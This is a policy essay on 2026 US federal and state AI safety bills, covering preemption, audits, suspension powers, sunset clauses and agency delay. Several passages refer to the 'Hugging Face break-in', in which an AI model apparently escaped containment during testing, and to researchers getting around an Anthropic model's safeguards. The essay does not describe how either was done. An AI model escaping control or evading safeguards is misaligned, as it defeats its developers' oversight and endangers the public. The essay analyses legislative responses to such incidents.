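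Events in June had already shown why the government might want a purpose-built power. Lacking a better tool, the Commerce Department used an export law to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call reports.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organizations to assess their models continuously. These assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1%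 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $100 billion.

By December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revised act the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as the Trump administration already does informally. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.

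The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of these proposals. It happened while OpenAI was testing its models, one of them an unreleased prototype, so a rule about release would not by itself have prevented it. A model could escape even during a test done before internal use. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). His proposal was less dramatic than a kill switch but better suited to that incident.

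Attention didn't get any of these bills through Congress before the election. In September, the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's request for unanimous consent to advance a separate shutdown bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026). The day before that report, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as essentially gone. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

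The bills changed as attention grew. A June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version overrode state laws only on transparency, audits and incident reporting. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. The bills moved away from what industry wanted, as one would expect from Culpepper's findings.

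If Leicht is right, bills should also have become vaguer, but the December proposals are more detailed than most earlier ones. He could fairly reply that the attention to these bills came from legislators and specialists, while ordinary voters were focused on data centers. The construction moratorium and the local bans fit his argument well. Part of Culpepper's view is also untested, because an industry may not fight hard until a strict bill is close to passing. So far, attention in Washington seems to have improved the drafts, but nobody knows how mass attention would affect them.

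### State laws passed more quietly

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk without making it a major public issue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes such bills as a handful each session among thousands on AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act came first, followed by Illinois's SB 315. All three rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares some of the differences:

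| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, and stronger |
| Local AI rules | Overridden | Not mentioned | Overridden |

Policy made quietly can still be contested. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes a lobbying battle that lasted several years before SB 53 passed. In 2024, two years before the Kill Switch Act, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy. This fits Culpepper's account, though a legislator who wants a law might also reasonably settle for one the governor will sign.

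Transparency laws have advantages for a technology that changes quickly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls transparency the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up. But companies write their own frameworks under these laws, so a company can comply while promising little.

California's definitions also leave a gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so that clause would not have required OpenAI to report it, though another might have, such as the one on models that deceive their developers. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office counts loss of control without mentioning injury.

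The states have at least corrected each other's laws. The Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) describes New York as building on California's law before Illinois added audits. The federal proposals would do more about catastrophic risk than these modest state laws, but Congress has not passed them.

### Can lawmakers write good laws in a hurry?

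Lawmakers can prepare for a crisis by drafting legislation before it happens. The July FRONTIER Act was the core of the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so its sponsors already had a text to work from after the break-in. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters said that comments from researchers and campaigners had improved the bill. Public criticism of an early draft can remove mistakes that nobody would have time to find in a crisis.

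A ready draft can also contain measures its drafters wanted for other reasons. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought before the attacks. Congress set 16 provisions to expire, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two as its legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. After a leak revealed the program in 2013, the provision's approaching expiry helped critics end bulk collection in 2015.

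Sunset clauses therefore seem to help most when new information arrives and someone is paying attention. An AI safety law might expire in a year when only the industry is following the issue. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring a public review on a fixed date while keeping the rules in force unless it votes to change them.

Staged powers let officials act on weaker evidence, because a small first step costs less if they are wrong. If a restriction costs *C* and would prevent a disaster costing *H*, it is worth imposing when the chance of disaster is greater than

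*C* ÷ *H*

If the disaster would cost $500 billion, a short suspension costing $2 billion is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.4%, but a permanent ban costing $200 billion is worthwhile only when it is above 40%. The July FRONTIER Act followed this logic by making suspensions temporary. Provisional orders to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and officials could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. These protections are sensible, though the attack on Hugging Face lasted five days.

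Expert agencies can correct details that Congress gets wrong and fill in those it can't foresee. The July bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the responsible official could raise that threshold but not lower it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 worried that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models trained more efficiently, a problem the official couldn't fix by raising the threshold.

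Agencies also need time. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although officials would get emergency powers almost immediately. If a company released a major model every three months, it would release six before most of the rules applied. Hashim and colleagues strongly favor the bill but call this delay its biggest problem.

During those months an agency would write detailed rules while few voters were watching, and Culpepper's findings suggest that business has the most influence under those conditions. The July FRONTIER Act created a similar risk by having developers hire their own assessors, who might be lenient with a paying client. However, it required government licenses for the assessors and a yearly report to Congress on their independence from the AI industry.
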